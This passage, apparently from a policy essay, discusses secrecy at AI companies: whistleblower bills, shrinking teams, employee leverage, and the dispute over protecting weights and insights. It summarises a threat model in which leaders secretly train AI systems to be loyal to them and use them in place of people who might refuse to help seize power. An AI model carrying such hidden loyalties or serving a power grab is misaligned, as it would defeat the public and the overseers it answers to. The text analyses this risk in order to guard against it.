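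In August 2026 Congress was considering several ways to close the gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protection and extend it to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who support these proposals, wrote that government employees have had this standard for decades and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic.

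A company might object that employees could use such a law to reveal trade secrets whenever they lose an internal argument about risk. Requiring a reasonable belief in a specific danger partly addresses this objection. Sending reports to officials also exposes less than publishing them, although the officials' copies can leak.

### When fewer people need to know

AI companies may soon be able to keep secrets among far fewer people. If AI systems do most of the research, a project that now needs 120 people might need five to direct it. If each person has a 2 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does falls from 91 percent to 10 percent.

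Tighter secrecy also means fewer people are in a position to object. Suppose the leaders order something seriously wrong, and each person who knows about it has a 5 percent chance of refusing publicly or reporting it. Somebody will almost certainly do so if 120 people know, but the chance falls to 23 percent if only five do, and is probably lower in practice because the leaders will have chosen those five.

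Employees also have power because a company can't operate without them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. NPR reported that in July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatures from OpenAI. A threat to resign would put much less pressure on a company whose AI systems could do the signatories' jobs.

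Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to an extreme case, the illegal seizure of power, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone attempting this has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* warned that AI systems could replace these people, and that a few leaders might secretly train the systems to be loyal to those leaders. It recommended that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties and that companies share information about what their systems can do.

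One reply is that weak security can also concentrate power, by letting a foreign dictatorship or a criminal group obtain a capable model. AI systems might also act as objectors if their developers train them to refuse clearly illegal orders, and they can leave a more complete record of their work than people do. But leaders who control the training and the records could weaken both safeguards.

Outside checks would help here without spreading the secrets. For example, if companies told regulators how many people had each level of access, as Delaney and colleagues proposed, a regulator could see that number shrinking and ask who could still object.

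### The dispute over how much secrecy is right

Aschenbrenner wants much tighter security because he expects AI systems to take over AI research. A country that stole the weights of such a system could automate its own research and quickly erase another country's lead. In the race that followed, neither side would feel able to stop for safety. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make powerful systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would not.

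He would protect insights as strictly as weights, since he thinks stolen insights could be worth as much to China as a tenfold increase in computing power. Researchers would work in secure rooms, undergo intensive vetting and give up some of their freedom to leave. He doubts companies can manage this without the government. He also argues that it will be less disruptive if companies start now than if officials impose everything at once in a crisis.

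In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say whether he was right. The main American accusations in 2026 were about distillation, which doesn't require stolen insights.

A longer lead over other countries also doesn't guarantee more safety, because a country's companies must agree to use the extra time for it. OpenAI's executives reportedly refused to slow their tests even though American companies were ahead of Chinese ones, because the American companies were also competing with each other.

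Brundage agrees with Aschenbrenner about weights but not about insights. He half-jokingly uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that protecting AI from the most capable states is either impossible or too slow to be worthwhile. He isn't one himself, because weights are very large and hardly anyone, even among researchers, needs to handle them directly. He compares weights to the digital keys behind secure websites, which companies protect successfully although billions of people rely on them every day.

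He suspects that protecting most algorithmic insights would cost too much because they are so easy to pass on. He would rather rely on controlling the chips that a thief needs to use them, though he would still protect some insights for a time. To make guarding weights cheaper, he wants governments and charities to pay for better protected chips and for free software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it.

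If Brundage is right, companies can avoid many of the drawbacks described above. A limit on how much data leaves a server doesn't stop an engineer from discussing a problem with another team or with METR, while a serious attempt to protect every insight has to restrict conversation. His argument is weakest in its reliance on chips, because a rival with enough of them could use leaked insights to train its own model. Brundage acknowledged that his argument assumes the United States keeps its export controls.

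Supporters of open research would publish much more, including some weights. Outside researchers can then study a model without asking its developer's permission, and smaller companies don't have to depend on a few large ones. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence of harm to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Its conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, but today's are far more capable. Brundage also values open models but doesn't think every model should be open.

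Cryptographers publish their methods so that others can attack them, and keep only the keys secret. This openness allowed Castryck and Decru to break SIKE while NIST was still considering it as a standard. If its designers had kept the method secret, people might have relied on it for years. The comparison with cryptography works well for research on monitoring, where Balesni and Korbak were lead authors of a paper that brought together researchers from competing companies. It works less well for weights, because a published model might give a criminal something to attack with, which a published encryption method does not.
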